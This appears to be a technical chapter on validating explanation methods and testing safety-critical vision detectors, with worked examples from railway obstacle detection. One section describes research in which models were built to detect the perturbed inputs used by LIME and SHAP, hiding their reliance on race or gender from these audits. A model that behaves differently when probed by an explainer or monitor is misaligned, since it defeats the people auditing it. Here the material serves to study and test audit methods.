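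As with Shapley values, the results depend on what fills the gaps, so engineers should repeat both tests with grey, blur and realistic background. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called remove-and-retrain, in which engineers retrain the network without the highlighted features and measure how much worse it performs. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, but it is not the network that will run in the train.

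A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. Suppose a detector measures the brightness of the background to correct for dusk. The background doesn't indicate whether a person is present, yet covering it changes the output. An engineer who sees the background highlighted may wrongly suspect a shortcut. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP among the methods that give credit to suppressor variables, and the deletion test does too.

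### Randomising the weights

An untrained network has learned nothing, so its heat maps should look different from those of a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of several image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training answers but could only guess on new images, so a method that explains what a network has learned should give different maps for them too.

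Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without any trained model.

When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions soon stopped matching the originals, but a bird in one photograph remained recognisable in the attribution map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the bird's shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned. An engineer who judges such maps by eye could therefore accept one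 from a network that has learned nothing.

Measuring the similarity is safer. One common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

The result also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each test picture contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp passed this version of the check. Engineers therefore have to run the check on their own network and their own scenes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both checks to detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight check to the new image classifier it introduces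 and reports that the classifier's maps changed greatly.

Passing the test rules out only the most basic failure. An explanation method can respond to every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP use often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this difference to build models whose predictions depended on race or gender for real cases but not for the altered copies. The researchers used data on reoffending, violent crime and credit.

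In the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked a harmless feature first in 91% to 100% of test cases, depending on the data set. SHAP failed to rank the sensitive feature first in 84% to 100% of cases. The deception was less complete for SHAP, because the models built to mislead it matched the original biased model in only 75% to 91% of cases.

This matters to a railway even if its supplier is honest, because an ordinary detector may also react to the grey patches themselves. Comparing photographs of the same scene with and without a vest avoids this problem.

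### Stability

To test stability, engineers make a change that should not matter, such as brightening the picture slightly or shifting it by a few pixels. They confirm that the output stays the same, then compare the explanations from before and after the change. One simple measure is Krishna and colleagues' "feature agreement", the share of top-ranked features that the two explanations have in common. If the explanations share 8 of their top 10 patches, feature agreement is 0.8.

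Stability is worth nothing without faithfulness. The output of an edge detector is very stable, and it contains no information about the network.

Explanations often change a lot when developers retrain a network. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, heat maps from networks with different random starting values had an average correlation of only 0.52, even though all the networks performed well.

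*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose two temperature sensors on the same axle give nearly the same readings. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first sensor, and the next may produce one that relies mainly on the second. A ranking of the sensors that stays the same across runs will then be wrong about one of the models, unless it declares a tie. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings.

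Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the share of reversed rankings below 1%. The average is useful for learning about the data or the training procedure. But a train runs one network, and an average over 25 others may not describe it. Engineers therefore have to repeat the explanation after every retraining.

### Enough inputs, and the right ones

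The arithmetic for failure-free tests also applies to explanations. If a reviewer inspects 300 randomly chosen heat maps and finds none centred on a vest, they can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all such heat maps are centred on one. This assumes that the reviewer notices every such map. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit rises to 1.25%.

The sample must also contain the suspected cue. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag that identified one age group. On X-rays without the tag, the heat maps did not clearly show that the networks relied on it. A random sample from the operational profile may contain few scenes that would reveal a shortcut, so engineers have to add known failures and scenes with suspected cues. They should report these separately, because the 1% limit applies only to the random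 sample.

### Whether the explanation bears on the sub-claim

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether small changes in one input affect the score. In the earlier example of a score that levels off at x = 1, integrated gradients gave x an attribution of 1 at x = 2. A model whose score is simply x/2 gets the same attribution there. A small change in x from that point alters the second score but not the first, so the engineer cannot tell from the attribution whether small changes affect the score.

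Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Second, when a model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's effect.

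A rule that uses only these attributions to judge how the output of a flexible model, such as a neural network, responds to a feature near a given input cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, a rule that detects sensitivity to the feature at least 90% of the time, whatever the model, will also raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some models that are not sensitive to it.

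This is a worst case, and ordinary training might never produce such models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard data sets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time to find its real effect, then checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

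The image experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a safety engineer would rather know about a whole object, such as a vest. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on changed inputs, which amounts to a black-box test.

Formal explanations reveal another problem with Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can rank features wrongly in models with yes/no inputs. A small invented model shows how this can happen. It sets a warning level from two inputs, A and B:

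| A | B | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 4 |

When A is "yes", the level is 1 regardless of B, so A alone is a minimal sufficient input. To calculate Shapley values for the first row, the engineer treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely for any unknown input. The average level is 1.5 when both inputs are unknown, 1 when only A is known, 0.5 when only B is known, and 1 when both are known.

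Learning A first lowers the level by 0.5, and learning it second raises the level by 0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore 0 and B's is −0.5, even though A alone determines the output and B makes no difference. The calculation is correct, but it describes how far the output is from an average of 1.5, so a Shapley value near zero is poor evidence that a model ignores an input.

Explanation methods that measure different things will often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same output disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and found frequent disagreement. They also asked 24 data scientists how they would resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

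A safety team can easily be tempted to keep the map that supports its claim. If one map highlights the vest and another highlights the outline, testing the component on photographs with and without vests can show which feature it relies on.

### Planting shortcuts to test the method and its readers

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if its readers overlook the flaw it reveals. The most direct way to find out is to give them models with known flaws. The procedure has five steps:

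1. Choose several plausible shortcuts, including some that are hard to see, and edit training images so that each shortcut appears with one label.
2. Train flawed models on the edited images and clean models on the originals.
3. Confirm which models rely on a shortcut by adding the cue to images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as flawed if this switches more than 85% of outputs to the associated label, and as clean if it switches fewer than 10% for every cue.
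4. Mix the models and give them to the people who will read the real explanations, with the same method and the same kind of images. Do not tell them which shortcuts to look for.
5. Count the flawed models they find (the detection rate) and the clean models they accuse (the false-alarm rate).

If readers identify all 29 flawed models, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%. The shortcuts need to vary, because testing 29 networks that all rely on vests would show only how well readers detect reliance on vests.

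Adebayo and colleagues used this approach on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images. For hand X-rays with the tag, the ideal heat map highlights only the tag. Maps from flawed models resembled this ideal, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.81, but maps from clean models, which ignored the tag, also resembled it, at 0.46 to 0.61. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

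They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. Each saw heat maps, scores for named concepts, influential training images or no explanation.

Participants who did not know about the shortcuts gave flawed models a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. The only group that rejected the models, with a median rating of 2, saw concept scores and already knew which shortcuts were possible.

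### What a clean explanation is worth

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a newer method. They trained a classifier on pictures of digits with accompanying text, and in 2% of inputs they planted a line of text that gave away the answer. Their method calculates how much the picture and the text each contribute to an output and flags outputs where the balance is unusual. At one setting, it flagged 81.0% of the outputs that followed the text shortcut and 4.4% of those without a shortcut.

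Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that an output rests on such a shortcut. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 would then rest on it. The method flags 162 of these and misses 38. It also flags about 35 of the other 800 and passes 765. Of the 803 outputs it passes, 38 rest on the shortcut, so a pass lowers the chance from 20% to 4.7%. A flag raises it to 82%.

These figures depend heavily on the two rates, as the table shows for the same 20% starting chance:

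| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a shortcut after a flag | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 4.4% | 82% | 4.7% |
| 56% | 28% | 33% | 13% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 36% | 19% |

The second row allows for small samples. Hasić and colleagues tested at most 15 inputs of each kind. If a method flags 12 of 15 shortcut inputs and 1 of 15 clean ones, its detection rate could be as low as 56% and its false-alarm rate as high as 28%, each at 95% confidence. The last row represents a kind of shortcut that the method rarely detects, so a clean result barely changes the engineer's opinion.

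Many clean results do not solve this problem, because a method that cannot detect a blurred background will miss it every time. The tenth clean map may therefore add almost nothing to the first. Ten clean maps would reduce the 20% chance to about one in 40 million only if they were independent evidence.

The method of Hasić and colleagues has this kind of blind spot because it looks for outputs that are unusual for the model. If everyone in the training pictures wears a vest, relying on the vest is normal for the model, and the method may not flag it. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss common shortcuts.

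Their rates also apply to single outputs, whereas a safety claim usually covers a whole model. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) comes closer because it reports results per data set. Its method found 79% of the planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms.

### What recent work has improved

In tests where researchers know the right answer, the best explanation methods now do much better than the older ones. In one of Hasić and colleagues' experiments, a classifier had learned to use only the text. KernelSHAP identified the text as the main influence for 40% of inputs. Their own method and InterSHAP, both of which separate the effects of picture and text, did so for all of them. Their method also located a planted mark in the picture almost exactly. It needs 45 to 71 seconds per input, so it suits checks before deployment rather than use on a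 moving train.

Planted shortcuts may still be easier to find than natural ones. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier studies of text classifiers for using only extreme cases. The 2026 results also come mainly from planted shortcuts in controlled models, so engineers should expect a lower detection rate for a weak cue that affects only some outputs.

A model's written reasons need a similar test. Engineers can add a cue that changes a driving model's action, such as a sticker on a sign, and count how often the text mentions it. If the cue changes the action in 100 scenes and the text mentions it in 30, someone who relies on the text would miss the real cause in the other 70. This complements the earlier test of removing the cause that the text gives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers ways to validate models' reports about themselves, and warns that partly understanding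 a model can create false confidence.

### What certification experts think

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues asked 15 experts about explainable AI (XAI) in early 2024. They all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland and knew something about both explanation methods and certification.

Several experts had successfully used explanations to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data. Projects failed when the intended readers could not understand the explanations, had no time for them or lacked the expertise to judge whether a correlation was real. SHAP was popular because it is free and easy to use, although the experts knew about the criticisms and doubted its reliability.

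They disagreed about how much explanations should matter in certification. One group expected them to matter little, because regulators can set performance thresholds and because explanations of complex models are neither robust nor complete. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to include them as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all thought explainability could not be truly measured, or at least not without user studies.

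Two experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements but currently have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. An explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest. Fresz and colleagues therefore ask whether the manufacturer must guarantee that an explanation is correct or the certifier must examine how it was produced.

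This gap matters because, as they read ISO 21448, manufacturers can use an interpretability analysis as a pass/fail criterion. If a manufacturer does this, planted-shortcut results would give the certifier something concrete to check.

The interviews are better evidence of what certifiers are likely to accept than of how well explanations work. Fifteen opinions cannot establish the latter, and the researchers recruited participants from their own networks. A later version of *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* adds recommendations for policy makers and researchers but reaches the same overall conclusion.

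### A good fault detector can be a poor proof of safety

Supporters of explanation have a good reply to many of the negative results. Nobody has to trust a heat map that highlights the vest, because it is only a reason to test. If it turns out to be a false alarm, the engineers have only taken some extra photographs. A flag from even the weakest method in the table above raises the estimated chance of a shortcut from 20% to 36%, which may well justify a test.

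A map that shows no shortcut gives no reason to run such a test. If the map is wrong, the shortcut stays in the detector and the safety argument contains a false reassurance. The same method can therefore be useful for finding faults but almost worthless for showing that there are none.

The reply does not hold for every method. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps highlighted tags that clean models ignored, and readers who were given no hint did not reject the flawed models. A method that raises many false alarms and misses most faults wastes test time, so users still need to measure both rates.

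*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that when a model is too hard or expensive to explain, regulators should rely more on validation, meaning evidence that its outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. Developers should still pay for explanations where the cost is reasonable. This proposal fits the asymmetry between flags and clean results, but validation data can contain the same shortcut as the training data, so validation can miss it.

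For the vest example, an engineer could write in the safety case, "A heat map led us to test the detector on people without vests, and it missed them no more often than it missed people with vests." The test results support that statement even if the heat map was wrong. If the engineer writes "The heat maps showed no shortcuts", the assessor should ask how many planted shortcuts the same method and readers had found.

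## Finding failures, explaining them and testing again

Engineers can alternate between black-box testing and explanation, explaining the failures they find and running new tests when a heat map looks suspicious. They provoke failures, group them and look for causes, then test each suspected cause by changing it alone. They also check whether the model reached its correct outputs for good reasons. After correcting the model or restricting its use, they measure the failure probability on data not used in the search for failures.

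### Provoking failures

Random sampling from the operational profile is a slow way to find rare faults. If fog at dusk makes up one scene in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 scenes will contain about one such scene. Engineers can find rare faults faster by choosing inputs deliberately.

Testers can divide the operational design domain (ODD) into combinations of conditions and look for those that have no test. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues do this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) for VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide five variables into intervals: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are closest and the previous advice. This gives about 55 million combinations. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed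 and ignoring the previous advice leaves 192,000.

They then remove combinations that cannot lead to a near miss, which means passing within 100 feet vertically. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 53 feet per second, so with ten seconds left it can come that close only if the height difference is below about 630 feet. This rule and a second one leave 76,416 combinations. The existing data had almost two million records but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The rest become a list of new tests.

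The second rule is too broad because it removes every encounter in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Two aircraft that are 50 feet apart and separating at 5 feet per second are still only 75 feet apart five seconds later. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed also excludes every encounter in which that aircraft climbs or descends. An assessor should check such exclusions before looking at the coverage figure.

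A camera has far more combinations to cover. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, point out that 50 conditions with two values each, such as day or night and wet or dry, give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. In combinatorial testing, engineers only require the test set to include all four combinations of values for every pair of conditions. Fifty conditions form 1,225 pairs, so 4,900 tests are always enough. Far fewer are usually needed, because each test covers one combination for every pair. Covering all groups of three takes at most 156,800 tests, which can still miss a failure that depends on four conditions.

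When some of these tests fail, engineers can look for combinations of conditions that occur in failed tests but never in passed ones. If every failed test took place on a wet road at night, and no passed test did, that combination may be the cause. *An exploration of combinatorial testing-based approaches to fault localization for explainable AI* (Kampel, Simos and colleagues, 2021) reviews this kind of fault localisation as a way of explaining AI systems.

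In a simulator, a program can search for failures automatically. It runs a batch of scenes, keeps those in which the detector came closest to missing the obstacle, varies them and repeats. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that fits a decision tree to the results during the search. The tree shows which conditions are less safe, and the program generates more tests under those conditions.

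All these tests need someone or something to determine the right answer, but a metamorphic test needs only a known relation between two outputs, so nobody has to label the input. For example, if a tester mirrors a picture, the detector's box should move to the mirrored position, and if they brighten the picture slightly, the box should stay where it is.

The German railway project *KI-LOK* used metamorphic tests to make more test cases from pictures that already had labels. The testers blurred the pictures, changed the lighting, applied filters and simulated lens errors, none of which changes the right answer. With unlabelled pictures, these tests can overlook consistent errors, such as a detector missing the same person before and after the change.

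### Neuron coverage as a guide

Some researchers have used neuron coverage to direct testing, choosing inputs that activate units no earlier test has activated. But full coverage is easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's units, and reports that further tests exposed faulty behaviour even after coverage reached 100%. Finer measures divide each unit's output into many intervals and require a test in each. According to *NPC* (2022), it is unclear how any of these measures relates to the network's decisions. Coarse measures can miss part of the decision logic, and fine ones need a huge number of inputs.

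*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) gives another reason to doubt these measures. Inputs altered to fool a network occur throughout the regions the measures define, so a passed test in one region is weak evidence about the rest of that region. The KI-LOK team also considered neuron coverage and concluded that it did not help. A high coverage score is not evidence of safety, though an engineer can still treat a unit that no test activates as a hint for a new test.

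### Why these tests give no failure probability

Tests that seek out hard cases do not estimate the probability of failure in operation, because the number of failures they find depends on how good the search is. If a detector fails in 40 of the 500 simulated scenes that one search runs, a better search of the same size would find more failures in the same network.

Coverage tests have a different weakness because they typically test each combination of conditions once, however common or rare it is. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a combination does not mean the system behaves correctly there. By the arithmetic for failure-free tests, a single pass supports only the claim that the failure probability in that combination is below 95%.

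### Grouping the failures with HUDD and SAFE

A search can produce thousands of failures, too many to examine one by one. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a white-box method for grouping them. HUDD computes LRP heat maps for the network's internal layers and measures how much they differ between each pair of images the network got wrong. It starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

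An engineer then looks at about five images from each group and tries to identify what they have in common. HUDD also selects new, unlabelled images whose heat maps are similar to those in the groups. People label only the selected images, and the developers retrain the network on the old and new data together.

The same research team then developed SAFE, a black-box successor:

1. VGG-16, an image classifier trained on a large collection of general photographs, turns each failed image into 512 numbers that describe its appearance.
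2. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, condenses these to 256 numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups images that lie close together and sets isolated ones aside as noise.
4. Engineers inspect a few images from each group.
5. SAFE selects new pictures that lie close to the dense parts of the groups, and people label them.
6. The developers retrain the network.

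In one run, a network that recognises head positions got 1,580 test images wrong, and SAFE sorted them into 20 groups. An engineer checking five images per group would have to look at 100 images.

SAFE is much faster than HUDD, taking at most 3.5 minutes compared with up to 65 for HUDD. But SAFE groups images by the similarity of their VGG-16 features, and the network under test may fail on two similar images for different reasons. HUDD at least groups images using calculations from the network under test.

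Attaoui and colleagues compared the two methods on six networks, including four driver-monitoring networks from work with the car supplier IEE. The table gives each network's accuracy before and after retraining, including retraining with randomly selected new pictures.

| Network's task | Original | Random new pictures | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
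| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

SAFE did best every time, but most of the large gains came from having more pictures. For facial landmarks, SAFE gained 34 percentage points and random selection gained 29. HUDD's lead over the better of two simple baselines was between 0.3 and 2.1 points.

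Even these leads may be overstated. After retraining, the researchers measured accuracy on the same test sets that had supplied the failures. HUDD and SAFE used those failures to choose new pictures, while random selection did not. SAFE leaves out new pictures that resemble none of the known failures, because they would not improve the result on that test set. A fair comparison would need a test set that none of the methods had used.

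### What a group of failures can reveal

The groups are more useful to a safety engineer than the gain in accuracy, because each one may need a different remedy. One group from the gaze network showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no output class. More pictures with the existing labels would not close this gap in the specification. Another group contained unlikely face positions that the simulator had produced, so the engineers should correct the simulator.

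The researchers knew every setting used for the simulated pictures, such as the angle of the head, and listed in advance which values were risky, for example a head turned so far that it hides one eye. Across three networks, the median share of groups that matched a risky value was 86% to 100% for SAFE and 57% to 88% for HUDD.

People also have to recognise the cause. Nineteen doctoral students looked at samples from SAFE's groups and chose the common feature from a list. They were right in 89% of cases with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that more images helped. Choosing from a list is also easier than thinking of the cause, as an engineer would have to. All the samples came from real groups, so the study did not measure how often people see a common cause where there is none. Engineers can check this by including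 a few sets of randomly mixed failures. If people confidently name a cause for those too, their answers for the real groups are weak evidence.

Two of HUDD's groups for the head-position network showed faces with visible white teeth. No teeth were visible in the training pictures, and Fahmy and colleagues suggest that they may have caused the network's errors. That is plausible, but the faces could also have differed in some other way. Rendering the same heads with their mouths closed would show whether the teeth mattered.

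Good predictions are not enough to confirm such a story either. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) describes classifiers that predict from a few features whether a simulated drive will be unsafe. Features chosen by the researchers' method worked best, but with randomly picked features, precision and recall were still mostly above 70% on one data set and 60% on the other. Someone who saw only the random features could easily have made up a reason why each one mattered.

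### How an error model exposed fog density

Sometimes engineers cannot see a common cause because it is missing from their list of conditions. In *AI for Safety*, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) describe such a case at the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. They used a random forest to estimate an AI component's reliability from scene features, as in the institute's earlier work on YOLOv5. They then examined the groups of scenes in the forest's data one by one.

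The forest may predict poorly for one group because it lacks an input feature, has too little data, or is an unsuitable model. Suppose two groups of pictures have the same recorded distance, object size and time of day, but the detector finds people in one group and misses them in the other. If more pictures and a different model don't improve the prediction, some unrecorded feature probably separates the groups. The researchers identified fog density as the missing feature by ruling out the other causes.

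The gap was in the forest's inputs, not necessarily in the detector's training pictures. It still matters for safety, because engineers who do not record fog density cannot set a limit for it in the ODD or check that their tests cover it. Under ISO 21448, this kind of hazard is an unknown unknown. The study is a single case, and finding one missing feature does not show that the list is now complete.

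Newer error predictors often read the detector's internal activations instead of a list of scene features. *LFA* (2026) describes this as more promising than using confidence scores, which can be misleading. Such a predictor may give a better warning while the vehicle is moving, but an engineer cannot tell from an unusual activation pattern which conditions to test next, such as fog.

### Explaining the successes too

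As with the vests, testing won't reveal a shortcut if the test set has no scene in which the shortcut fails. The Lamarr Institute's *Why AI needs to be explainable* gives another example, in which a network recognises a pedestrian by the pavement and may miss the same person on a cycle path of a different colour. If every pedestrian in the test set is on a pavement, this shortcut produces no failures to group.

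Engineers therefore also need to explain a sample of correct outputs. They can draw some at random and add others from conditions with a suspiciously high success rate. If the heat maps pass the faithfulness checks described earlier, engineers can then group them with SpRAy or another clustering method.

Engineers also need the successes to tell whether a feature shared by many failures is linked to a higher failure rate. Suppose a detector is tested on 600 rainy scenes and 400 dry ones, and misses people in 30 of the rainy scenes and 20 of the dry ones. It fails in 5% of scenes in both kinds of weather, so rain makes no difference to the overall failure rate. An engineer who looks only at the 50 failures might think rain is the main cause, because 30 of them happened in rain.

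HUDD and SAFE measure how much the images in a group resemble one another compared with the other failures. They do not compare failures with successes, so an engineer has to check separately that the shared feature is more common among failures.

### Changing only the suspected feature

A count like this can still mislead, because rainy scenes may also be darker. A paired test, like the earlier comparison of scenes with brake lights on and off, avoids this problem.

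In an example with invented figures, heat maps of correct detections suggest that a person detector relies on high-visibility vests. The engineers photograph 400 people beside a track, each once with a vest and once without, in the same place, pose and light. The detector misses 2 of them with vests and 31 without.

| | Missed | Photographed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vest | 2 | 400 | 0.5% |
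| Without a vest | 31 | 400 | 7.75% |

Only people whom the detector found in one photograph and missed in the other count as evidence about the vest, and there are at most 33 of them. If the vest made no difference, each would be equally likely to be missed only with the vest or only without it, and 31 or more of 33 would be missed only without the vest about once in 15 million such tests.

In field records, 5% of the people the train meets wear no vest. The overall miss rate is therefore 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 7.75% = 0.86%, and the people without vests account for 45% of the misses. Testing only on vest wearers would have given a miss rate of 0.5%. At a place where half the people wear no vest, the miss rate would be 4.1%.

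The 0.86% is only a rough estimate. It assumes that the 400 scenes resemble real operation in every respect except clothing. The detector also missed only two vest wearers, so the true miss rate for that group could be about 1.6%. The test is much better evidence that wearing a vest affects detection than of how often the detector will miss someone.

It also leaves open which feature of the vest matters. A vest has a bright colour, reflective strips and strong contrast with the background. The engineers could repeat the test with a bright jacket that has no strips, then with a pale grey one. They could also hang a vest on a signpost. If the detector reports a person there, the vest alone is enough to trigger it.

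New photographs are expensive, so engineers often edit existing ones. Foggy Cityscapes, for example, contains the street photographs from the Cityscapes data set with artificial fog added. netidee's *Base object detection vs uncertainty estimation approaches* uses it to test detectors trained on the clear photographs. An engineer who suspects that fog causes a detector's failures can run the detector on both data sets and compare the results scene by scene.

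Engineers can check whether the editing itself causes misses, as it could in the brake-light test, by using the same software to replace the vest with another vest. Suppose the detector misses 2 people in the original pictures, 12 when the software swaps the vest and 31 when it removes the vest. About 10 of the 29 additional misses may then be due to the editing. A small set of real photographs would show whether the remaining effect also occurs without editing.

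### Correcting the model or narrowing the ODD

Once a paired test has confirmed the cause, engineers can try to fix the failure by retraining the detector on more examples of people without vests. But retraining can also make a network worse. The gaze network's accuracy fell slightly, from 95.95% to 95.80%, after retraining with randomly selected pictures. Engineers should therefore rerun all their earlier tests after each change.

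Some failures need a remedy other than more training. The tool paper *HUDD* (2022) gives the example of borderline cases, for which engineers might add a second camera at another angle. If a person's head hides one eye from the camera, more training will not make that eye visible.

Engineers can also narrow the ODD. The train operator in the example could use the detector only in fenced depots where everyone has to wear a vest. This would reduce the number of people without vests, but not to zero, because a child who climbs the fence will not be wearing one. If 1% of people had no vest, the overall miss rate would be 0.57%, but the detector would still miss about one in thirteen people without vests. A limit on fog density works only if the train can measure the fog and stop in time.

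ISO/PAS 8800 allows for components that meet their requirements in only part of the input space. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines how to determine the conditions in which a lidar detector meets its target. Several separately trained networks process the same scan, and the method calculates each detection's uncertainty from their outputs. Rejecting uncertain detections can reduce reports of objects that do not exist. It may also discard a real obstacle, so engineers have to count both kinds of error before they decide which conditions to allow.

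### Endless patching

Engineers can keep correcting and subdividing without making the component safer. Cheng and Yan analyse this problem using what they call believed equivalence. Experts define an equivalence class, such as sunny scenes on straight roads, and can keep it as long as all the tests in it give the same result.

Suppose the detector then misses a white car on a straight, snow-covered road in sunshine. If it should have found the car, the engineers have to correct the detector. If they conclude that the class was too broad, they can split it, for example by adding snow as a condition.

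Cheng and Yan prove that splitting can always make the results consistent again, by adding a category that separates the new case from all earlier ones. That category may contain only one picture, and adding it does not improve the detector.

They tested automatic splitting on a network that keeps a car in its lane. After 80,000 tests, their program had divided the network's six inputs into 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. By then the number of splits was growing only slowly, and most new tests agreed with the earlier ones. However, these intervals combine into about 11.7 million classes, so more than 99% of the classes contained no test, and a new test that fell into one of them had no earlier result to contradict.

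A new class is useful if engineers can describe it without referring to the failures in it and can use it to predict the results of tests they have not yet run. A class described as "snow on the road" may meet both conditions, unlike one described as "scenes like picture 4,817". If each round of corrections uncovers as many new causes as the last, the engineers should reconsider the sensor, the network's design or the ODD.

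### Measuring again on fresh data

The images that exposed a fault were too hard to give a fair estimate of how often it occurs. After retraining they may be too easy, because the network may now recognise those 31 people from having learned from their pictures or very similar ones. The old failures are still worth keeping to check that the fault has not returned.

The engineers therefore need a fresh representative sample to estimate the new failure probability. If the target is at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters with people without vests, they need 2,995 such encounters without a miss to show it with 95% confidence. If 5% of people have no vest, a random sample would need about 60,000 encounters to include that many. Sampling people with and without vests separately, then weighting the results by how often the train meets each group, requires fewer encounters.

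If the detector fails this test, the engineers will probably want to examine the new failures and start the loop again. The sample then becomes development data, and the next version needs a new sample. As with choosing among several versions, repeated attempts give an inadequate detector more chances to pass by luck. Engineers who plan for at most five attempts can keep the overall chance of this below 5% by requiring 99% confidence in each attempt, which takes 4,603 encounters without a miss each time.

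## A worked case: obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

A driverless freight train on an open railway line must detect people, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings. Gleirscher and colleagues estimate how often a camera-based detector on a train with no staff on board would miss such an obstacle.

The study's method combines white-box analysis, statistical tests and explanations. It gives a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, about 300 times below the study's limit. The study did not test a real detector, and its error rates are assumptions based on published reports. The result also depends heavily on six detection channels failing independently.

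### The design and the target

The hazard is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when there is one. The limit is 10⁻⁷ such misses per hour, or one in about 1,100 years of continuous operation. Gleirscher and colleagues consider this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

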